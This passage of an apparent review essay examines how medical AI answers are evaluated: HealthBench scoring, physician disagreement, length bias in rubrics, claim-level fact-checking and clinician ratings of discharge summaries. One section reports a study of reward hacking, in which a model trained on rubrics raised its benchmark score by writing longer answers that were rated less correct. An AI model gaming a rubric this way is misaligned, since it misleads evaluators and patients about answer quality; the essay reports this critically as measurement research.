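A conversation's score can also be negative. HealthBench includes negative scores when it averages across conversations, then raises the average to zero if it is negative. In a chart that OpenAI published with GPT-5, the older GPT-4o scores 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Its average may well have been negative before it was raised to zero.

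### How often two physicians agree

OpenAI also released a set of judgements in which physicians applied the consensus criteria themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer checked against one criterion. Two to five physicians judged each case, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

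The physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all the labels were passes. Two physicians who each passed 77% of cases at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65% of them. Kappa is therefore roughly (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.36. The exact value depends on how one counts the cases with three or more physicians, but it stays close to 0.37. The labels in the 2024 legal research study had a kappa of 0.77, though on a small sample and a different task.

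The same figures imply that when one physician judged a criterion unmet, a second agreed only about half the time. If a single physician's verdict has a reliability of 0.37, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.54 for the average of two physicians' verdicts and 0.75 for five. Two physicians per case are enough to estimate how much physicians disagree in general, but their verdicts provide little evidence about which physician is right in a given case.

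Model graders seem to do about as well as physicians at this task. In *MeditronFO* (2026), for instance, the model Gemma-4-31B matched physicians' labels slightly better than other physicians did.

These judgements cover only the 34 consensus criteria. Agreement on the other criteria could be higher, because a specific criterion such as "lists fainting as a reason to seek urgent care" leaves less room for interpretation than a general standard for handling emergencies. It could also be lower, because OpenAI chose the consensus criteria partly for physicians' agreement on them.

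### What the unexplained 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each label as the sum of an overall average, the physician's leniency, the criterion's difficulty and a remainder. Physician identity accounts for 2.4% of the variance in the labels, the criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is unexplained.

The low figure for physicians suggests that OpenAI could not have prevented most of the splits by retraining or excluding a few harsh or lenient graders. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the share of cases with a split fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

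They call the 81.8% a "case-level residual" and interpret it as two kinds of noise, using terms from *Noise*, a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Pattern noise arises when a physician reacts to a particular case differently from colleagues, and occasion noise when the same physician would have judged the case differently on another day.

This interpretation overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the individual case. If two physicians apply the same criterion to two answers, and both pass the first and fail the second, they agree completely. But the model still assigns the difference between the answers to the remainder.

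The published figures allow a rough correction. When two physicians each label a case 0 or 1, the expected variance within the case is half the probability that they differ, here 0.225 / 2, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement within cases makes up about 62% of it. About two percentage points of this come from differences in leniency, which the model already counts under physician identity. About 60 of the 81.8 points are therefore disagreement, and about 22 are differences between answers that the physicians saw in the same way. Adding these 22 points to the criterion's 16 gives 38% of the variance as shared between two physicians, which is close to the kappa calculated above, as expected.

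The main finding therefore holds in a weaker form, since disagreement over particular cases is still by far the largest component. No one knows how much of it could be removed. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that they cannot separate the two kinds of noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. If much of the 60 points is occasion noise, better rubrics would not help much, since physicians would often disagree with their own earlier verdicts. Asking some of them to repeat a few hundred judgements a month later would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

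A second analysis avoids the missing-term problem by trying to explain when physicians split instead of which labels they gave. The criterion accounts for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they split. No two of the 26 specialties differed significantly. A statistical model using features such as answer length and criterion wording predicted splits only slightly better than guessing (an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). It would therefore be hard to identify contentious cases in advance and send only those to a larger panel.

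### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The kind of uncertainty in a conversation did make a clear difference. Physicians had labelled some of the conversations for this in a separate process. Uncertainty was "reducible" if more information could resolve it, for example when the user had left out a relevant detail or phrased the question ambiguously. It was "irreducible" if medicine had no settled answer.

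| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | Reference |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. A plausible explanation is that two physicians who know the evidence on a treatment is weak can agree that a good answer should say so, but when the user leaves out important facts, each physician has to imagine the patient. In the lisinopril example, one might picture a healthy 45-year-old and the other a frail 80-year-old who also takes diuretics, and they could reasonably disagree about whether the answer was urgent enough.

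Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that test designers could reduce disagreement by filling information gaps in the scenarios. This is sensible for many purposes, but real patients leave things out, and asking for the missing details is one of the skills that HealthBench is supposed to test. It might be better to keep the messages incomplete and tell the graders what kind of patient would typically send each one.

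The effect is also small. The uncertainty labels explain about 3.4% of the variation in splits, roughly as much as the criterion does. Borgohain and Mariathas do not describe adjusting this comparison for the criterion. If physicians applied different criteria to conversations with missing information, such as whether the model asked a follow-up question, part of the effect could come from those criteria being harder to judge.

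### Expert opinion or guidelines

Even if physicians agreed with each other, their rubrics could still be wrong. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion. As Borgohain and Mariathas summarise the argument, a test based on clinical guidelines with tracked versions might produce less disagreement. It would also be easier to maintain, because a criterion that names its guideline can be found and corrected when the guideline changes. A criterion that records only what a physician believed in 2025 may go on rewarding outdated advice.

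The objection is strongest for doses, drug interactions and screening intervals, where authoritative guidance usually exists. It is weaker for much of what HealthBench covers, because guidelines rarely specify how many questions to ask before giving advice or how to explain a risk to a worried parent. Guidelines also differ between countries, so a test for users worldwide would need a separate reference standard for each health system. ClinConsensus points out that HealthBench doesn't cover Chinese guidelines. Finally, physicians did not disagree more often in the cases with irreducible uncertainty, which suggests that unsettled medical questions were not the main source of disagreement.

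The guideline-based frameworks Yu and colleagues wrote for their kidney disease study are a reasonable compromise, but writing similar ones for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would take much more work than for 42 questions on one disease.

### Long answers and long lists

A more serious problem, in my assessment of the evidence, is that additive scoring favours answers that mention more things.

 

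In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, Allen Li makes this argument against a prominent 2026 *Science* paper by Brodeur and colleagues. The *Science* paper's most quoted result is that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89% on a set of patient management cases, while physicians scored 34%.

One question in those cases asks how to investigate unexplained weight loss. Its rubric has 22 items worth 19 points in total, with no deduction for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. In another of the paper's experiments, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The plan still scored one point out of two, which meant "helpful". In a hospital, that many tests would cost a great deal and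 could harm the patient.

Li also notes that the physicians' 34% came from an earlier publication with different graders, so the gap cannot be attributed to the model alone. The paper's best comparison tested o1 and two attending physicians on the same 76 emergency patients. At triage, o1 put the correct diagnosis first for 67.1% of patients and the physicians for 55.3% and 50.0%. At admission, when far more information was available, o1 did so for 81.6% and the physicians for 78.9% and 69.7%.

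Li overstates the admission result by describing o1 as equivalent to the physicians. The model led the second physician by about 12 points, and a non-significant three-point gap from the first doesn't establish equality in a sample of 76 patients. The triage result is also evidence against long lists explaining everything, since only the first diagnosis counted. Brodeur and colleagues reasonably warn that existing benchmarks may overstate how well models would do with messy clinical data, but their warning doesn't address the rubric's lack of penalties.

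HealthBench has penalties, but they carry much less weight than the rewards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to classify the benchmark's criteria. They found that 76.1% of the weight is on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 22.5% is on criteria that require the grader to check that a statement is correct or that a fault is absent.

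They also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical rubrics other than HealthBench's and tested it on HealthBench during training. Its score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Three leading language models then compared answers from before and after training without seeing a rubric. On a seven-point scale, they rated the new answers higher for completeness (5.44 against 4.60) but lower for factual correctness (4.36 against 4.78) and conciseness (4.04 against 5.42). Excluding ties, they preferred the old answers in 57% of comparisons. Physicians might have judged the answers differently than these models did, but the result is a good reason not to treat a rising rubric score as proof of better answers.

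Length may also help explain why physicians scored low when they wrote HealthBench answers without AI assistance, since busy doctors tend to write short replies. Inspect Evals lists their score as 0.13. Physicians who could use models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone. In the lisinopril example, a single sentence telling the patient to ring a pharmacist about pausing the tablets would score 8/26, or 0.31, although it may be the most useful thing to say.

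Still, long checklists can catch omissions that could hurt someone, such as a missing warning about fainting or a missing question about other medicines. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a medical model, found that its starting model lost HealthBench points mainly by leaving out required content, and much less often through penalties. But the score gives similar credit for content a patient needs and content that only makes the answer more thorough.

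### Adjusting for length, and recent scores

OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional (2026), corrects for length. It covers work that clinicians might give a chatbot, such as advice on a patient's care, documentation and research. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations that physicians had written, so it relies less on invented users than the original HealthBench does.

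The evidence-traceable benchmark uses a similar correction, which in simplified form is:

adjusted score = score − b × (length − reference length)

Here b is the number of points that an extra character typically earns. To estimate it, the researchers gave two models the same cases under three prompts that produced answers of different lengths. This is better than comparing naturally verbose models with terse ones, because a model that writes more may also know more. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment applies to each answer before averaging (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

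The correction reduces how much padding can raise a score, but it applies equally to necessary warnings. It also does not make an answer safe. Suppose that 1,000 extra characters typically raise a score by 0.03. The two additions that raised the ibuprofen answer from 0.19 to 0.65 might take 200 characters, so the correction would subtract less than 0.01.

It can nevertheless change a ranking. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares the company's small medical model with several larger ones. These are the unadjusted scores, out of 100, for models that reason before answering:

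| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 51.5 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 23.1 | 49.3 |

KMed-31B leads on Hard, but when scores are adjusted for length it falls behind both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. NAVER trained it from Google's Gemma-4-31B, partly on rubrics. Its scores on four multiple-choice medical tests stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's. In the version that answers without reasoning first, the largest gains on Hard were in context awareness (from 9 to 36) and completeness (from 21 to 46), while accuracy rose from 35 to 44. Learning to ask for missing details is a real improvement, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

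Scores from different reports are hard to compare because the graders differ. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 for the original HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional, while NAVER used GPT-5-mini for both. When Inspect Evals reran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 250 of the HealthBench Hard conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, Claude scored 0.205, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper. The standard error was 0.017, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Developers may also correct their own scores. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its published HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

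## Rating whole answers, sentences or single claims

In HealthBench, physicians judged a whole answer against one criterion at a time. Raters can also judge an answer sentence by sentence, or check each factual claim separately. Rating smaller units makes it clearer what each rating refers to, but it takes longer, and the units can lose their context.

### The same answers rated both ways

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in October 2025 as LongQAEval, had physicians rate the same answers in both ways. The study used 100 questions that patients had asked on K Health, a clinical app. Each question came with an answer by physicians, and the researchers added one by GPT-4 and one by Llama-3.1-Instruct-405B.

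Six physicians, hired through the freelance site Upwork, worked in two groups of three, and each group rated 150 answers. They judged correctness (consistency with current medical knowledge), relevance to the question, and whether the answer communicated risks. They rated whole answers in some batches and up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer in others, with each sentence highlighted within the full text. The researchers collapsed the five-point ratings to three points before measuring agreement.

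They also combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as passing on risks if any sentence was about risks.

| Agreement (Randolph's kappa) | Whole answers | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
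| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, regardless of how often raters use each label. With three labels, a kappa of 0.90 means two physicians gave a sentence the same rating about 93% of the time, and a kappa of 0.74 means they agreed on about 83% of whole answers.

The physicians agreed on correctness more often when rating sentences than when rating whole answers, but this may be because they rarely objected to a sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average correctness of sentences was 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians' answers. If these averages are roughly the shares of sentences rated correct, two people who each rated 97% of sentences correct at random would agree on about 94% of them, which is no worse than the physicians did. For whole answers, the same calculation gives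 a chance agreement of about 78%, a little below the observed 83%. Rating sentences may therefore not have helped the physicians agree on which ones were wrong.

There is still good reason to expect rating by sentence to suit correctness better than relevance. One patient asked whether the acne drug isotretinoin is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. The physicians' answer includes a sentence on the kind of acne that the drug treats. A rater can check that sentence in a reference book without reading the question or the rest of the answer, but its relevance depends on both. Physicians might also disagree about whether it is useful background or padding. One such sentence has little effect on their rating of the whole answer.

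Agreement about risks was low either way. A physician has to think of the risks the answer should have mentioned, and two physicians may think of different ones. Bologna and colleagues suggest that future studies try giving raters a checklist of risks.

The choice of unit also changed which answers scored highest. Rated as whole answers, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, well below GPT-4's (0.92) and Llama's (0.93), but rated sentence by sentence, they scored highest of the three. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked the physicians' whole answers down for being short, and that rating sentences removes this bias. But raters may also have marked whole answers down for leaving out something important, which they couldn't detect from a single sentence. In that case, the sentence scores are too high. Asking raters to give a reason for each deduction would help to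 separate these explanations.

At the end of the study, the physicians rated six early answers again. For correctness, they matched their own earlier ratings 97% of the time on whole answers and 86% on sentences. Six answers are too few to be conclusive, but the result is another reason not to assume that sentence ratings are more reliable.

### Rating only some of the sentences

The physicians took an average of 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate its sentences. Bologna and colleagues found that rating only three sentences took about as long as rating a whole answer, and that the scores correlated at more than 0.8 with those from all six sentences.

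Some of this correlation is automatic, because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, the average of three would correlate with the average of all six at √(3/6), or about 0.71. The finding is therefore weaker than it seems, but sampling is still a sensible way to compare the average correctness of two models on a fixed budget.

Rating a random sample of sentences would be a poor way to screen individual answers. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a random sample of three has a five-in-eight chance of missing it.

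### Splitting text into claims

A single sentence can be partly true and partly false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found this in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. Its method splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the percentage of them that a chosen source supports. Many later methods take the same approach.

Min and colleagues tested FActScore on model-written biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. A language model drafted a list of the facts in each biography, one group of annotators corrected the list, and another group labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%. Errors were more common later in the biographies, so a rater who checks only the opening sentences will probably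 overrate a model's accuracy.

Two people labelled the same facts in a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the model. Given how often annotators used each label, this corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.73 to 0.93.

The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but medical answers often don't, because guidelines conflict and a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong date.

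FActScore also measures only precision, the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, and not recall, the share of the necessary facts that the answer contains. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she came to the throne.

### Precision and recall for a four-sentence answer

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, measure both. In outline, their procedure has four steps:

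1. Split the answer into sentences, and each sentence into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the drug, and remove irrelevant or repeated claims.
3. Check each claim against a trusted source and label it supported, not supported or contradicted.
4. Split a reference answer into claims in the same way, and check which of them the model's answer supports.

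The scores are then:

precision = (supported claims / all claims) × (1 − contradicted claims / all claims)

recall = reference facts that the answer supports / all reference facts

The overall score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either part is low.

In an invented example, a person who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a language model which painkiller to use for an arthritic knee. The model generates this answer: "Ibuprofen relieves pain, and you can buy it without a prescription. For knee arthritis, it usually works better than paracetamol. Taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer with warfarin, and even regular use does not change warfarin's effect."

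| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Ibuprofen relieves pain | Supported |
| People can buy ibuprofen without a prescription | Supported |
| Ibuprofen usually works better than paracetamol for knee arthritis | Supported |
| Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | Supported |
| Paracetamol is usually safer than ibuprofen for people on warfarin | Supported |
| Regular use of paracetamol does not change warfarin's effect | Contradicted |

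FActScore would give this answer 5/6, or 0.83. With the penalty for the contradicted claim, precision is 5/6 × 5/6, or 0.69. Suppose the reference answer contains four facts: the bleeding risk with ibuprofen, the greater safety of paracetamol, the need for extra blood tests during regular paracetamol use, and the signs of bleeding that need urgent care. The model's answer covers two of them, so recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.58.

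Without the false claim, the answer's precision would be 1.0, but the answer would still be poor. It opens with two sentences in favour of a drug that this patient should normally avoid. Moving the warning to the top would make the answer safer without changing its score. The second sentence favours ibuprofen while the last favours paracetamol, and the patient never learns which consideration matters more. The labels don't record this conflict because both statements are true.

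Recall does reveal the two missing facts, but only because the reference answer included them. It also gives both facts equal weight, although leaving out the signs of internal bleeding could be fatal.

People can mislead each other with true statements too, which researchers call "paltering" when it is deliberate, according to a review in *JANUS* (2026). In a study of news articles, *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) concluded that even when many facts survive, they can be misleading if caveats and conditions are lost.

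### Medical claims that do not split cleanly

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applied FActScore's splitting instructions to medical answers based on doctors' replies on Reddit. One answer said that the doctor may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare, and the splitting model turned the condition into a claim that the tests are rare. Two annotators judged only 14 of 75 claims from three answers valid, compared with 28 of 39 when the model followed MedScore's own instructions for medical text.

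More recent systems do better. Jung and colleagues had two doctors check 469 claims, and the doctors judged about 96% of them faithful to the original sentence.

How finely to split an answer into claims is still a matter of judgement. The guidelines for physicians in *MedAgent-R1* (2026) require one fact per claim, so a sentence saying that metformin is the first choice for diabetes and lowers blood sugar by a given amount becomes two claims. In *MedSNIP* (2026), annotators merged claims that depended on each other, such as three clinical features that together suggest a form of leukaemia. These rules are compatible because each fact about metformin can stand alone, while the signs of leukaemia mean much less separately. Merging also keeps the links between claims, such as "because" and "therefore", that a rater needs to notice a step that does not follow. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports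 mixed evidence on whether splitting helps with checking facts.

### How far experts agree on claims

Jung and colleagues took their questions and reference answers from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a medical question. Two doctors independently labelled a sample of claims. They agreed on 69% of 129 claims for precision (kappa 0.519) and 83% of 119 facts for recall (kappa 0.658).

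Precision was probably harder to judge than recall because the doctors had to choose from three labels instead of two, and had to compare each claim with a full review rather than look for a fact in a short conclusion. On both measures, they agreed with each other less than the freelancers who checked biographies against Wikipedia.

The doctors needed about six minutes per claim. Huang and colleagues' method produces about 14 claims per answer, so checking one answer at that speed would take well over an hour. Rating a whole answer took four minutes in the CQA-Eval study. Researchers therefore tend to have experts check a sample and a language model check the rest, as Jung and colleagues did.

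In the main comparison, the best system reached an F1 of only 0.337 when it could not look up the Cochrane review itself. In later tests, reported in October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411. A claim counts as not supported if the review doesn't mention it, even if it is true, so these low scores do not mean that most of the claims were false.

Experts find it much harder to agree on whether a text is misleading. For *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026), three annotators marked errors in 240 computer-written texts about subjects such as weather, phones and ice hockey. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which can be read like kappa), was 0.81 for the average number of incorrect facts per system and −0.07 for misleading content.

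The 0.81 means the annotators agreed on which systems made more factual errors, but alpha was only 0.55 for the number of incorrect facts in each text. For misleading content, alpha per text was also close to zero, at 0.03. Misleading passages may also have been rare, which would make agreement harder to measure. GPT-5.1 marked 35 misleading passages and 284 incorrect facts in the same texts. The texts were not medical, but doctors who judge whether an answer gives a false impression probably face a similar difficulty, since they have to guess what a reader will conclude.

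### Different evidence, different verdicts

Whether a claim passes can depend on the source used to check it. Huang and colleagues split the same medical answers into claims with their own method, then had language models check the claims in several ways. On average, 63% of an answer's claims passed when checked against a collection of medical literature, 93% when checked against the doctor's original reply, and 95% when a medical language model relied on its own knowledge. The literature score was low mainly because the search often found no relevant passage, so many true claims failed.

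Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, found a similar problem across five fields of research. They scored model-written paragraphs with two tools. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, checked claims against a single survey article for each topic, while VeriScore checked them against web search results. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.22.

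Human raters then judged a sample of 958 claims, with two people per field. Their agreement with each other on whether a claim was factual had a kappa of 0.30 overall, ranging from 0.57 in the life sciences to 0.06 in the arts and humanities. Their verdicts matched VeriScore's at a kappa of 0.27 and OpenFActScore's at 0.05. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may arise because the raters relied mainly on the same web excerpts that VeriScore used, so it may not mean that VeriScore is the better measure. To measure the effect of shared evidence properly, researchers would have to assign different sources to raters at random.

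Agreement can be much higher when raters only have to read a short passage. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators judged whether the quotations supplied by models supported the models' clinical claims, and reached a kappa of 0.853 on 70 cases. But this task tests groundedness, not factual accuracy.

### Precise yes/no questions

Another way to narrow a rater's task is to ask more specific questions about the whole answer. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google test of this approach in metabolic health, which covers conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The researchers replaced broad rating scales with a larger number of specific yes/no questions. Physicians did not write a new weighted list of these questions for each conversation, as they did with HealthBench's criteria.

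Raters agreed with each other significantly more when answering yes/no questions than when using rating scales, as measured by the ICC, although the text of the announcement gives no values. Answering the full list of questions took too long, so the researchers kept only those relevant to each case. This cut rating time by more than half, making the method faster than the rating scales, and agreement stayed high. Yes/no questions do not guarantee agreement, though, as HealthBench's physicians showed.

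The Google researchers also tested whether the scores would fall when answers got worse. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, they had a model answer health questions once with the person's full data, and once with key test results removed and an instruction not to use personal data. An automated grader consistently gave the second set lower scores on the yes/no questions, but not on the rating scales. This is useful evidence of validity, because the researchers knew in advance which answers should be worse. But if many of the questions asked whether an answer used the person's data, the instruction not to use it guaranteed part of the drop in scores.

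The shortened list may also hide omissions. The researchers automated the selection by having Gemini read the patient's question and the model's answer and decide whether each yes/no question was relevant. It was right 77% of the time. Gemini might drop a question about kidney function because the answer never mentions kidney function. Selecting the questions before anyone sees the answer would avoid this.

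## Rating coherence: clinical summaries and long arguments

Checking an answer claim by claim misses the connections between claims that make it coherent. Yang and colleagues found that researchers seldom rate coherence. Those who do often mean different things by it.

### What raters mean by coherence

| Fault | Invented example | What a rater has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A summary calls a man a lifelong non-smoker and later advises him to cut down from ten cigarettes a day | Two passages in one answer |
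| Step that does not follow | "The lease requires written notice. The tenant gave notice by phone. The notice was therefore valid." | A conclusion and the reasons given for it |
| Poor order | Instructions for taking a drug come before the warning that some patients must not take it | The sequence of the whole answer |
| Changing answers | A chatbot advises a patient to stop a tablet on Monday and to keep taking it on Tuesday, with no change in the question | Several answers to one question |

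Contradictions can be subtle. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes software that compares clinical summaries with patient records. It checks for clinical states that cannot occur together and for events in the wrong order, such as a breathing tube removed before a transfer in the summary but after it in the record.

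Steps that do not follow are a particular problem in long arguments, because one bad step can invalidate everything that depends on it. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being sound, and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are sound is only 61%.

Researchers have long used these terms inconsistently. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people evaluated computer-generated text. The papers used 204 names for what Howcroft and colleagues judged to be 71 distinct qualities. "Coherence" had eight different meanings, including good order, suitability to the context, correct content, and fluency combined with grammar. The papers didn't define the quality being rated in 279 of the 478 individual evaluations.

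The researchers themselves found this sorting difficult. In a trial before they finalised their instructions, even the five most consistent annotators reached an agreement of only 0.25 (Krippendorff's alpha) on which quality a paper's raters had judged. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the low agreement supports the main complaint, since specialists often could not tell what the raters had judged.

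### Crowd workers and experts

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had five crowd workers and three experts score each of 1,600 computer-written summaries of news articles. *SummEval* defines coherence as how well the sentences form an organised whole, and consistency as agreement with the source article, which is closer to groundedness. Neither definition mentions self-contradiction.

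The crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did at first (an alpha of 0.49 against 0.41), but the two groups' average scores barely correlated. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because averages of several raters with that much agreement should correlate if both groups are measuring the same thing. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities, as if they were scoring a general impression. For example, one summary repeated a word ("caught on camera camera camera") but was factually accurate. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

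The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they reviewed large differences and could see each other's scores. Even then, they disagreed most about coherence and relevance. In trials before *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), annotators who rated the same four qualities agreed barely more than chance would predict, so the study kept only coherence and consistency.

### Thirty-one clinicians and 30 discharge letters

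A hospital discharge letter tells a patient's general practitioner (GP) what happened in hospital and what should happen next. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) had GPT-4o summarise 30 such letters in Dutch for a Belgian project called FRAIT. They had adapted the letters from the records of deceased patients, changing identifying details and some clinical ones. Sixteen hospital specialists, 13 GPs and two other health professionals each rated all 30 summaries in May and June 2025.

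For each summary, the raters answered 61 yes/no questions about layout, such as whether a requested section was present, and 33 about content. If content was wrong, they marked it as missing, irrelevant or hallucinated, meaning not in the letter. They also rated the whole summary on a four-point scale.

The answer was "yes" for 88% of the layout ratings and 78% of the content ratings. These are the content results for some of the sections:

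| Section | Correct | Missing | Irrelevant | Hallucinated | Median agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 83.7% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 92% |
| General details | 72.8% | 3.4% | 20.1% | 3.8% | 82% |
| Conclusion | 68.4% | 25.9% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 82% |
| Medication | 67.8% | 18.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 69% |
| All sections | 77.5% | 15.6% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 84% |

The last column appears to be the share of raters who gave the more common answer. With 31 raters, this share cannot fall below 52%, so 69% for medication is rather low. The median for layout was 97%.

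Missing information was the most common error overall. In the medication section, most of the supposed hallucinations concerned whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed, not which drug it was. In one letter, vitamin D was on the admission list but not the discharge list. GPT-4o labelled it "unchanged", and some raters counted this as a hallucination. Raters also differed in how they interpreted prompt instructions such as "show temporary medication".

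Deschepper and colleagues report a median kappa of 0.36 between pairs of raters but an ICC of 0.945 for all questions combined. They attribute the gap partly to the layout questions, where nearly every answer was "yes". A simpler explanation, averaging over the 31 raters, accounts for almost all of it. If one rater has a reliability of 0.36, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of 31 raters a reliability of 31 × 0.36 / (1 + 30 × 0.36), or 0.946. The article does not state which kind of ICC it reports, but the figures fit an average over the whole panel.

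If so, the ICC of 0.776 for the overall ratings implies a reliability of only about 0.10 for one clinician. This may be partly because the 30 summaries were similar in quality. One model wrote them all with one prompt, and nearly 70% of the ratings were "good" or "very good". But the 0.945 does not show that a hospital can rely on one doctor to judge each summary.

To reduce variation between raters, Deschepper and colleagues held workshops to refine the prompt, and they recommend clearer prompts and standardised criteria. They also recommend giving raters protected time, because the rater who disagreed most with the others had started and finished late. Clearer prompts would probably help most with medication, but they are unlikely to be enough, because even in the section with the highest ICC for content, the same calculation gives a reliability of about 0.30 for one rater. Raters probably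 also need a written rule for when a missing detail is important enough to count.

Ten more percentage points of correct content roughly doubled the odds of a better overall rating, while layout had no detectable effect. The layout questions tested whether GPT-4o had followed the requested format, so they provide little evidence about whether that format puts information in the best order for a GP.

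FRAIT has no error category for self-contradiction. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch study of 292 cases, has no separate scale for it either. Clinicians in that study scored completeness, correctness and conciseness.

### Labelling every sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked notes of GP consultations, most of them written by GPT-4. Eighteen set-ups with different prompts or procedures each produced 25 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript to find hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript with the note to find clinically relevant omissions. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

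| Error | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44%) |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17%) |

The rates look low partly because they are calculated per sentence. Across the 450 notes, there was about one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three notes. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The 3.45% omission rate also understates the share of relevant information that was missing, because the total sentence count includes greetings and other remarks that don't belong in a note.

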